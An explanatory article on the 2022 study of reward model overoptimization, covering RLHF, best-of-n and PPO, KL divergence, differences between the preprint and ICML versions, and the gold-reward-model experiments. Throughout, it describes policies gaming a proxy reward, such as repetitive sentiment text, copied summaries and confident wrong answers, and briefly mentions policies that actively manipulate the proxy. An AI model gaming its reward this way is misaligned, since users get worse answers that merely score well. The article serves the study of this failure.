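# How the 2022 reward model overoptimization scaling-law paper became a standard reference

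## Reward models, optimization against them, and what was known before the study

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models. Engineers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. At first, the scores rise and human readers also find the responses better. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in quality and fitted curves to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their paper (the 2022 study) has become a standard reference for the effect.

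### The three stages of training

The 2022 overoptimization study concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Its setup is based on that of InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

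Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model such as GPT-3 continues the text it receives, which is often not what a user wants. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. In reinforcement learning, a system that chooses outputs is called a policy, so the model at the end of this stage is called the initial policy.

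Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for some 33,000 prompts. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. To tie these numbers to the labelers' choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

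$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred by a labeler. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices the labelers made (for each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice). These probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them the same, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

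In the last stage, the policy writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the policy to raise the scores. The method is affordable because no person needs to read these responses. It can also go wrong for this reason, since training optimizes the reward model's score and improves the responses only to the extent that the score matches their real quality.

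### Best-of-n, PPO and the KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, and the initial policy has only three possible responses:

| Response | How often the initial policy gives it | Reward model score | True score |
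|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A few minutes." | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| B: "Six minutes, then cold water." | 35% | 1 | 1 |
| C: three confident paragraphs that recommend twelve minutes | 5% | 2 | −1 |

This reward model has picked up from its training data that long, assured responses usually win. That is right for most prompts and wrong for this one, so C gets the top score although B is the best response. What best-of-n does with the error depends on n:

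| n | Average reward model score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.56 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 1.96 | −0.92 |

With four draws, C seldom appears, and selection mostly replaces A with B. With 64 draws, C appears 96% of the time and is selected whenever it does. The reward model has the same error in every row of the table, yet a little selection still helps.

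Reward models sometimes prefer the worse of two outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then tested whether human evaluators and reward models preferred the edited versions. When the improved summary was also shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time.

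Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, though Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT and the 2022 study, changes the policy's weights, whereas best-of-n leaves them unchanged. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the responses that scored above expectation more probable and the others less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy from its recent state, but many small updates can still move it far from where it started.

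Researchers measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the optimized policy π from the initial policy is the average, over responses y that π gives to a prompt x, of the logarithm of y's probability under π divided by its probability under the initial policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the egg example, a policy that always gives B is log(1/0.35), or about 1.05 nats, from the initial policy, and one that always gives C is log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, away. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie on score, which gives 3.2 nats for best-of-64.

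The KL penalty subtracts λ times the log ratio from the reward, which lowers a response's reward more the further the policy has raised its probability above the initial value. (Many papers write β for λ, but in the 2022 study β is a coefficient of the fitted curves.) *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. The paper also gives a formula for the optimal policy under this penalty, which multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the egg example, λ = 1 gives A, B and C in proportions of 31, 50 and 19%. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that the policy almost always produces C. Later work, such as *Equilibrate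 RLHF* (2025), still uses the same pairwise loss and KL penalty.

### What researchers had seen before October 2022

Overoptimization was known before 2022. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on a positive-sentiment task without the KL penalty. The policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily" with exclamation marks. The experiment used a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of human labelers, so that idea was already in print too.

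Their summarization experiments failed in a different way. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet 71% of the sentences in those summaries were copied verbatim from the post. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and described a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the labelers rewarded. The reward model had learned what they rewarded, so the fault lay in the labels. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people really want as the main thing their own setup leaves out.

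The clearest precursor is an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, again on Reddit summaries. They trained a range of policies with PPO against one reward model, an early version with 1.3 billion parameters, varying λ so that some policies stayed close to the starting policy and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so higher scores went with worse summaries. The paper says that the policy eventually "overfits", and also calls this "over-optimization".

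This is the same rise and fall that the 2022 study found, but here people judged the quality, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulation. The curve covers only one reward model on one task, so it cannot show how the peak would move with a larger reward model or more preference data, and Stiennon and colleagues fitted no formula to it. They also found the effect with a scorer that was not learned. When they used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

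By the spring of 2022, the word "overoptimization" was in ordinary use. Ouyang and colleagues, including Schulman and Hilton, justified their KL penalty as a way to mitigate "overoptimization of the reward model".

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested for overoptimization without collecting new human judgments each time. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive because reward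 models trained on halves of the same data may share errors, which the comparison would not detect. When they asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different points in training, the ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, a regularity that the 2022 study built on. If the policy changes by a small amount ε, the KL divergence grows as ε², because it is zero at the initial policy and cannot go below zero. The reward grows in proportion to ε, because the initial policy is not already at a maximum of the reward. The reward therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues accordingly use this square root, which they call d, as the variable in their fitted curves. However, the line in Bai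 and colleagues describes reward model scores and gives little indication of where human opinion turns down. The argument also holds only for small changes to the policy, and Bai and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the line fitted so much of training.

Hilton and Gao, two of the 2022 study's three authors, had already published part of their method in an April 2022 OpenAI post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*. The post presents best-of-n as a clean way to study the problem. Its most useful part is a method for estimating best-of-n results at many values of n from a single set of responses. Suppose a researcher draws N responses, with N larger than n, and ranks them from worst to best by the reward model. The response at rank i is the winner in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ groups of n. Weighting each response's true score by that fraction and adding up the results estimates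 the expected true score of best-of-n.

The post also says roughly where the true objective peaks. In the settings OpenAI had studied, including summarization, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need n of around 60,000 to get that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. At small KL divergences, however, the post notes that best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does. The 10-nat figure is therefore a rule of thumb for reinforcement learning only, and the post doesn't explain how it depends on the reward model.

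### The cost of human labels

Turning these observations into a law would have required repeating the human-judged experiment many times, with reward models of different sizes and different amounts of data, and at many points along each curve. Gao and colleagues say the obstacle was the expense of human labels. Estimating a preference rate accurately enough to detect the small differences of interest takes many labels, and fitting a curve takes many such estimates.

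Measuring a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 independent comparisons. A curve with ten points therefore needs 25,000, and one curve for each of ten reward models needs 250,000. The summary dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds 64,832 comparisons, and the training portion alone took thousands of labeler hours. Individual labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had already run into this problem at a much smaller scale. Their Reddit summarizer trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons, which they attributed to noise, and they noted how expensive it was to repeat training runs with human labelers.

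The 2022 study avoided this cost by having a large, fixed reward model, the gold reward model, supply the labels instead of people.

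## From arXiv preprint to ICML paper

The study appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and as a conference paper in July 2023. Both versions report the same experiments and numbers, but their interpretations and stated limitations differ, so some claims have support in only one version.

### October 2022

Gao and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv, an open repository of research papers, on 19 October 2022. OpenAI's page for the paper, which gives only the abstract, has the same date. Gao also announced the paper by posting a link to it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers discuss AI safety.

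Gao, who posts as leogao, began by saying that short formulas describe overoptimization "surprisingly well" and that their coefficients change smoothly with scale. He suspected that there were deeper theoretical reasons for this. He also proposed initial links between the terms of the formulas and David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four Goodhart categories, which describe ways a proxy can fail. The two relevant below are regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in the proxy, and extremal Goodhart, where strong selection reaches unusual cases in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

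The post is blunter than the paper about one limitation. The setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people really want, and Gao wrote in the post that this gap "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right objective.

The post ends with a hiring call for people who want to connect alignment theory with experiments. Gao wrote that he wanted to use large language models to study Goodhart's law, inner alignment (whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on) and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). The preprint's discussion closes with a similar hope for work that connects conceptual and empirical alignment research. The study's first audience was therefore a community that had theories of Goodhart's law but few measurements to test them.

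Replies to readers' questions under the post added some details that are not in the paper. One commenter asked about the finding that a KL penalty has the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues replied that this result was sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and that they were less confident in it than in the paper's other results. It had failed to hold under some other settings, though they had also seen it recur in other environments. The paper includes the warning about hyperparameters but not the lower confidence. They told a reader who asked another question that they had done little qualitative analysis of how the responses change under heavy optimization. Other commenters questioned the Goodhart interpretation of the curves and asked about ensembles. The reply about ensembles included a guess that they would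 do badly in their simplest form.

### Review at ICML

Gao and colleagues then submitted the paper to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had a deadline of 26 January, 14 weeks after the preprint. ICML required anonymous submissions but allowed authors to post preprints, so a reviewer who had seen this one would have known who wrote the paper. According to the conference calendar, ICML released reviews to authors on 13 March and decisions on 24 April, and final versions were due on 31 May. The paper appeared as a poster at the conference, held in Honolulu from 23 to 29 July 2023, and was published on pages 10835 to 10866 of volume 202 of *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR).

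No reviews of the paper appear to be public. ICML used OpenReview, which can display reviews, for its 2023 reviewing, but ICML (2025) described publishing reviews of accepted papers as new in 2025. Readers can therefore compare the two versions but cannot tell which changes, if any, reviewers requested.

The arXiv copy is still the October 2022 text, written before peer review, and includes none of the revisions described below. The forum post also links to this copy.

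### What changed in the text

The ICML paper adds no experiments to the arXiv preprint. Both versions have 26 figures and the same abstract, model sizes, fitted formulas and table of training settings. Neither links to code or data. Anyone who cites the study for its measurements can use either version.

The largest cut is in the discussion of Goodhart's law. The preprint has a subsection for each of the four categories, whereas the proceedings version lists all four but covers only the regressional kind. The cut removed the explanation of why the gold score falls. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the fall and for β, the coefficient that sets how strongly the gold curve bends downward. In the proceedings, they conclude only that regressional Goodhart cannot produce the fall under their assumptions about noise, so either the noise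 breaks those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart is involved. Anyone who credits them with the extremal explanation has to cite the preprint. The same explanation underlies the forum post's prediction that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human labels would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

ICML limited submissions to eight pages of main text, which could be enough to explain this cut. The authors may also have trusted the argument less by then, because they had already conceded to a forum commenter that most of the categories are hard to separate cleanly.

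The proceedings version also omits two cautions from the preprint's subsection on adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. The first is that the scaling laws may break down once models are capable of this, and the second is to be careful when extrapolating from them. Little is lost, since the list of future work in both versions includes the possibility that adversarial Goodhart breaks the trends.

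The second deletion matters more to readers. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beats chance, and that large reward models don't need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold. In a preprint footnote, they write that the result on large models "contradicts some other internal findings" and so may be an artifact of the setup. In the proceedings, they still say it may be an artifact but no longer mention the contradiction. Unless they had resolved the conflict by then, people who read only the reviewed version won't know there was unpublished evidence against the result. The preprint's footnote is worth reading before relying on the threshold to plan an experiment with little preference data.

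The additions make the proceedings paper more careful than the preprint in two places. One is a new sentence in the limitations, which states that the simulated setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy reward model approaches the size of the gold one. A proxy as large as the gold model and trained on unlimited gold labels could copy it almost perfectly, so overoptimization would nearly vanish in the simulation. With people as the judges, a reward model of the same size would still make mistakes. A commenter in the forum thread had made the related point that a large proxy with plenty of data should closely approximate the gold model.

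This limitation affects one of the main results. The proxies in the study range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model has 6 billion, so the largest proxy is half the size of the model it imitates. Part of the improvement with size may come from the proxy getting closer to the gold model, and that part would not carry over to human judges. No experiment in the study separates the two effects. A paper that cites the study for the claim that larger reward models are more robust should also mention the lower bound, which appears only in the proceedings version.

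The other addition is a sentence in the caption of an appendix figure on how well the curves extrapolate. In both versions, the authors explain that they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats and then tested it on new data up to about 10 nats, which made it a true advance prediction. In the longer caption, they add that they chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and tested them on the rest, but this is a weaker check because the formula's shape already reflected the data it had to predict. In both introductions, they write that the laws "make accurate predictions", without making this distinction.

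Most of the other changes are matters of wording:

| Part of the paper | Preprint (2022) | Proceedings (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, on why the work matters | avoiding "dangerous misalignment" | avoiding "catastrophic misalignment" |
| Introduction, gold score before any optimization | zero "by definition" | zero "by convention", since the zero point is arbitrary |
| Order of the figures | main gold-score curves first, diagram of the setup second | diagram first, curves second; two later figures also trade places |
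| Results on data size | more data gives less "goodharting" | more data gives less "overoptimization" |
| Discussion of KL divergence as a measure | there "exist" changes to a policy that raise the KL divergence and neither score | such changes "may exist" |
| Throughout | "KL distance" | "KL divergence" or "square root KL" |
| Limitations, closing line | hope for work that joins conceptual and empirical research | no closing line |
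| Related work, on misalignment | "catastrophic outcomes" | "existentially catastrophic outcomes" |

The figures are in a new order, so a citation to a figure by number is ambiguous unless it also names the version. The change from "distance" to "divergence" corrects a loose term. A forum commenter had objected that the KL divergence is only locally a distance, and the authors had answered that it did not need to be one. The peer-reviewed version uses stronger language about risk, though one might expect peer review to soften it.

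### The reference list

The proceedings version includes all 56 entries in the preprint's reference list, a mixture that is unusual for a machine learning paper. More than half are cited as preprints. The journals cited include *Artificial Life*, *American Psychologist* and the *Stanford Law Review*. The list also has an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra on how advanced AI might lead to a takeover, a post by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar on Krakovna's personal blog, a DeepMind blog post on specification gaming, and a shared Google document by Paul Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge.

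The informal sources mostly support the paper's framing. Gao and colleagues cite the Krakovna and Kumar post among theoretical models of Goodhart's law, the Google document for limits on a proposed way to supervise stronger AI systems, and Cotra's post for the claim that misalignment could end in catastrophe. The best-of-n estimator and its KL formula, the training algorithm and the InstructGPT setup all come from technical papers, many of them by OpenAI researchers. None of the measurements depend on the informal sources. The reference list also helps explain how one paper could reach two groups of readers, since much of the theory it drew on had not appeared in journals or conference proceedings.

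### Citations and the Paper Digest ranking

Paper Digest, a service that tracks research papers, publishes a citation-based list of the 15 most influential papers from each year of ICML. The study ranks eighth for 2023 in the March 2026 edition, according to Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2023 Paper* certificate (2026). ICML accepted 1,828 of 6,538 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2023 Venue Overview*, so eighth place is within the top half of one percent of accepted papers. At the conference, the study was one of 1,673 posters and was not among the 155 papers given oral presentations.

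Paper Digest compiles the list automatically from citations in research papers and granted patents and updates it often, so the rank applies only to one edition. The certificate gives the rank but no citation count or breakdown by year. It also shows an "impact factor" of 7 without a definition. This is not the same as a journal's impact factor, which is an average across the journal's articles.

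The rank is good evidence only that many people cite the study. A paper that cites Gao and colleagues for a single mention of overoptimization in its introduction counts as much as one that repeats the experiment. A citation also doesn't show which version the citing author read, since someone who has read only the 2022 arXiv text can copy the 2023 proceedings entry into a bibliography.

The bibliography dblp lists the 2022 preprint and the 2023 proceedings paper as separate records. A citation index that does the same will show a partial total for each, and adding the totals can count a citing paper twice if the index has linked it to both. Others can therefore check a citation count only if they know the index, the date of the search and whether the count covers the preprint, the proceedings paper or both.

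## How to run the gold-reward experiment, and what it found

The 2022 experiment followed the usual stages of RLHF, with the gold reward model in place of the labelers. This let the researchers repeat the process with many proxy reward models and measure the true score throughout each optimization run.

### The gold model, the labels and the proxies

Gao and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both on the human-written InstructGPT demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data) to get the initial policies. The prompts cover many kinds of task, as in InstructGPT, so the experiment resembles training a general assistant.

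The researchers' gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human rankings. Within the experiment, its score is the true score by definition. It stays fixed and always gives the same response the same score, so the researchers didn't need to average repeated judgments of one response. It is also larger than every proxy, which leaves room for the proxies to make errors.

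Next, the policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold score "preferred". They also tried picking the preferred response at random, with odds from the Bradley-Terry formula, but got noisier results. The fixed rule is less realistic, since its labels are far more consistent than those of human labelers.

They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure each proxy's validation loss, its average loss on pairs it wasn't trained on. In the main experiments, they trained the proxies on the other 90,000.

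The proxies use the GPT-3 architecture with an added output that gives a single number, and they range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they were barely more accurate than chance and didn't fit the smooth trends seen in the larger ones.

### Optimization settings and score scales

The researchers then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. They set λ, the strength of the KL penalty, to zero in every PPO run except those that tested the penalty itself, because the penalty had widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues list these settings:

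| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward model, Adam learning rate multiplier | 0.0167 |
| Reward model, batch size | 64 |
| PPO, Adam learning rate multiplier | 0.004 |
| PPO, batch size | 256 |
| PPO, clipping parameter | 0.2 |
| PPO, timesteps per rollout | 256 |
| PPO, minibatches per epoch | 128 |
| PPO, GAE bootstrapping parameter | 0.95 |

Adam is the algorithm that updates the network's weights, and GAE is a method PPO uses to estimate how much better than expected an output was. Most of the PPO values are defaults, and according to the preprint, other values might produce different trends. An exact rerun isn't possible from the paper alone. The preprint gives the learning rates as multipliers of an unstated base rate, and its text omits the number of prompts behind each plotted point and the method used to estimate the KL divergence for PPO.

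To make scores comparable across reward models, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

The proxies also had to be corrected for overconfidence, because the fixed labeling rule always favored the response with the higher gold score. If two responses' gold scores differ by only 0.1, the better one should win 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, but in the training data it always wins. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made its probabilities best match the gold model's on a validation set. Without this step, the gap between proxy and gold scores, which several of the results below depend on, would mean little.

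Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the optimization runs. Best-of-n is unaffected, since multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. They think PPO is probably unaffected too, because Adam's updates don't depend on the scale of the loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to runs with a KL penalty, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so values of λ from two papers are comparable only if both use the same reward scale.

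### Estimating the score of best-of-n

The direct way to measure best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, keep the one with the highest proxy score, look up its gold score, and repeat. Each trial uses up 1,000 responses and gives one number. The 2022 study instead uses the estimator from OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, which reuses one set of N responses for every n. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues derived it in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), the paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web. In symbols, it is

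$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G(y_i)$$

where G(y_i) is the gold score of the response that the proxy ranks i-th from the bottom, and the fraction is that response's share of wins among all groups of n.

For example, suppose four responses have gold scores of −1, 0, 2 and 1, in order of rising proxy score. They form six pairs, and the response with the higher proxy score wins each pair. In the same order, the responses win zero, one, two and three pairs, so the estimate for best-of-2 is (−1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3)/6, or about 1.17. The estimates are 0.5 for n = 1, 1.25 for n = 3 and 1 for n = 4, so the gold score rises up to n = 3 and then falls.

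The estimator averages over every possible set of n responses from the N independent draws. Each set is a valid best-of-n trial, so the estimator is unbiased. Gao and colleagues compare it with a cruder method that repeatedly draws n responses from the stored set with replacement. That method is noisier and understates the amount of selection when n is close to N. When n equals N, it misses the top-ranked response in about 37% of repetitions.

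The weight on the top-ranked response is n/N. At n = N, the estimate for a prompt depends on a single response, so a best-of-n curve is noisiest at its right-hand end. Anyone rerunning the experiment can reduce this noise by drawing several times as many responses as the largest n of interest, or by averaging over many prompts.

The outcome for a single prompt can be erratic. Gao and colleagues print the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", including these:

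| n | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts. The table also shows how much the gold model can differ from a human judge. It scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, and the experiment counts that as an improvement.

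The estimator works with any second scorer in place of the gold model. *WebGPT* used a reward model trained on a separate part of the human data. This reward model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, though the researchers expected it to be too optimistic at much larger n. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, applies the estimator to 64 responses per question, with the language model GPT-4o as the second scorer.

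### The KL formula and its correction

The gold score is the vertical axis of the study's plots, and the horizontal axis is based on the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated it with the formula introduced earlier:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A rough argument explains the first term, log n. Best-of-n is similar to sampling only from the top 1/n of the initial policy's responses, and restricting a policy to a set of probability 1/n gives a KL divergence of exactly log n from the original. Best-of-n has a softer cutoff, so its divergence is a little smaller. To get the exact value, let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the initial policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under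 that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, the largest value in the study, it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10.0 nats. Sixty times as many samples therefore add only 4.1 nats. One of the PPO policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained for summarization ended 19 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n would need about 485 million samples to get that far.

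The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. OpenAI's April 2022 post on Goodhart's law gives the formula for distributions without point masses, which are single outcomes with positive probability. Every response from a language model is a point mass, so a policy can write the same response twice, which produces a tie.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always picks the better output, its divergence from the original model is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. In the first section's egg example, with three possible responses, the exact divergence of best-of-64 is 2.8 nats, while the formula gives 3.2.

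This matters more when the policy is more likely to repeat itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000, δ must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of a 50-token response is far below that if each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of one half, but short factual answers can be much more likely. If the best response to a question has a probability of 1 in 1,000, best-of-60,000 almost always selects it and is 6.9 nats from the initial policy, while the formula gives 10.0.

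They also tested Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, on a few prompts. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at about n = 20. This is close to a worst case, though, because they hand-picked the prompts and used reward functions that favored either the model's most probable responses or its shortest.

In the 2022 study, the error probably makes little difference on prompts that call for long responses. The plots may overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n but never understate it, so the true curve can only lie further to the left. As Beirami and colleagues point out, published curves based on the formula may therefore understate how much best-of-n gains per nat. The finding that best-of-n needs less KL divergence than PPO still holds after the correction. The fitted coefficients for best-of-n are less reliable, because moving points along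 the horizontal axis changes the fit.

A rerun can use a better estimate from Beirami and colleagues, which needs only n and ε, the probability of the selected response under the initial policy. Let K be the value that the old formula gives, and let $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$, the chance that n draws all miss a response of that probability. The estimate is then

$$q\,\bigl[K + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\bigr] + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}$$

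The average of this over selected responses never exceeds the old formula, and it closely followed the exact divergence in the examples that Beirami and colleagues computed. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the average is still an upper bound on the exact divergence. They found no exception in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

They also prove a limit that can help catch bugs. If the same reward model selects the best sample and judges the comparison, the win rate of best-of-n against the initial policy can't exceed n/(n + 1). For n = 4 the limit is 80%, so a win rate above that by more than sampling error means the code has a mistake.

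Some later papers have adopted the correction. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound, and in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues describe their best-of-256 policy as at most about 4.5 nats from the starting policy.

### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of data by holding the proxy at 12 million parameters and varying the number of comparisons it trained on. They also tried every combination of proxy size and data size for best-of-n, which takes less compute. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. No proxy learned much from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and above that, larger proxies generally improved faster.

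A batch size of 64 turns 2,000 comparisons into only about 31 weight updates, so the small proxies might simply have been undertrained. The researchers checked this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons for four epochs, which gives as many updates as one epoch on 8,000:

| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 |
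| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 |

Training repeatedly on the same comparisons hardly changed the loss and didn't change the gold score after optimization. Training on four times as many different comparisons worked much better. So in this setup, a team with 2,000 labels has to collect more, because longer training can't make up the difference. The labels here have no noise, so 2,000 human labels may well be less useful.

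The researchers also suspected that a proxy's validation loss alone determines how much optimization it can withstand, whether more parameters or more data reduced that loss. If so, a low-compute test on held-out pairs would predict the result of a compute-intensive one. They compared validation loss with the gold score of best-of-1,000 sampling and called the result only weak evidence for the idea.

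### The size of the policy

To test whether a larger policy finds a proxy's errors sooner, the researchers optimized the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. That gap measures how far the proxy overstates the policy's quality, so the larger policy exploited the proxy about as much as the smaller one. The larger policy didn't reach its peak sooner either, because it moved less far from its starting point in the same number of PPO steps.

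Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may just be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, which would improve the starting point and leave the effect of the reward unchanged. This possible explanation draws on other researchers' finding that RLHF with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The experiment does not test the explanation. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that two policy sizes, one five times the other, are too few to establish a trend.

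### PPO against best-of-n

PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence. Its gold score rose more slowly per nat, peaked at a larger divergence and then fell more slowly. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy because it can select only from responses sampled from that policy. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced. If the steps keep pointing in roughly the same direction, the distance d grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that number. The researchers saw approximately this pattern without a KL penalty.

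PPO's later peak on a shared KL axis does not show that it is safer or more robust than best-of-n, because KL divergence counts every change to the policy, including changes that neither reward model responds to. If the initial policy chooses equally between "big" and "large" and the trained policy always writes "big", each such choice adds 0.69 nats without making the response better or worse. A small change in the right place can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method, but that nobody should use it to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

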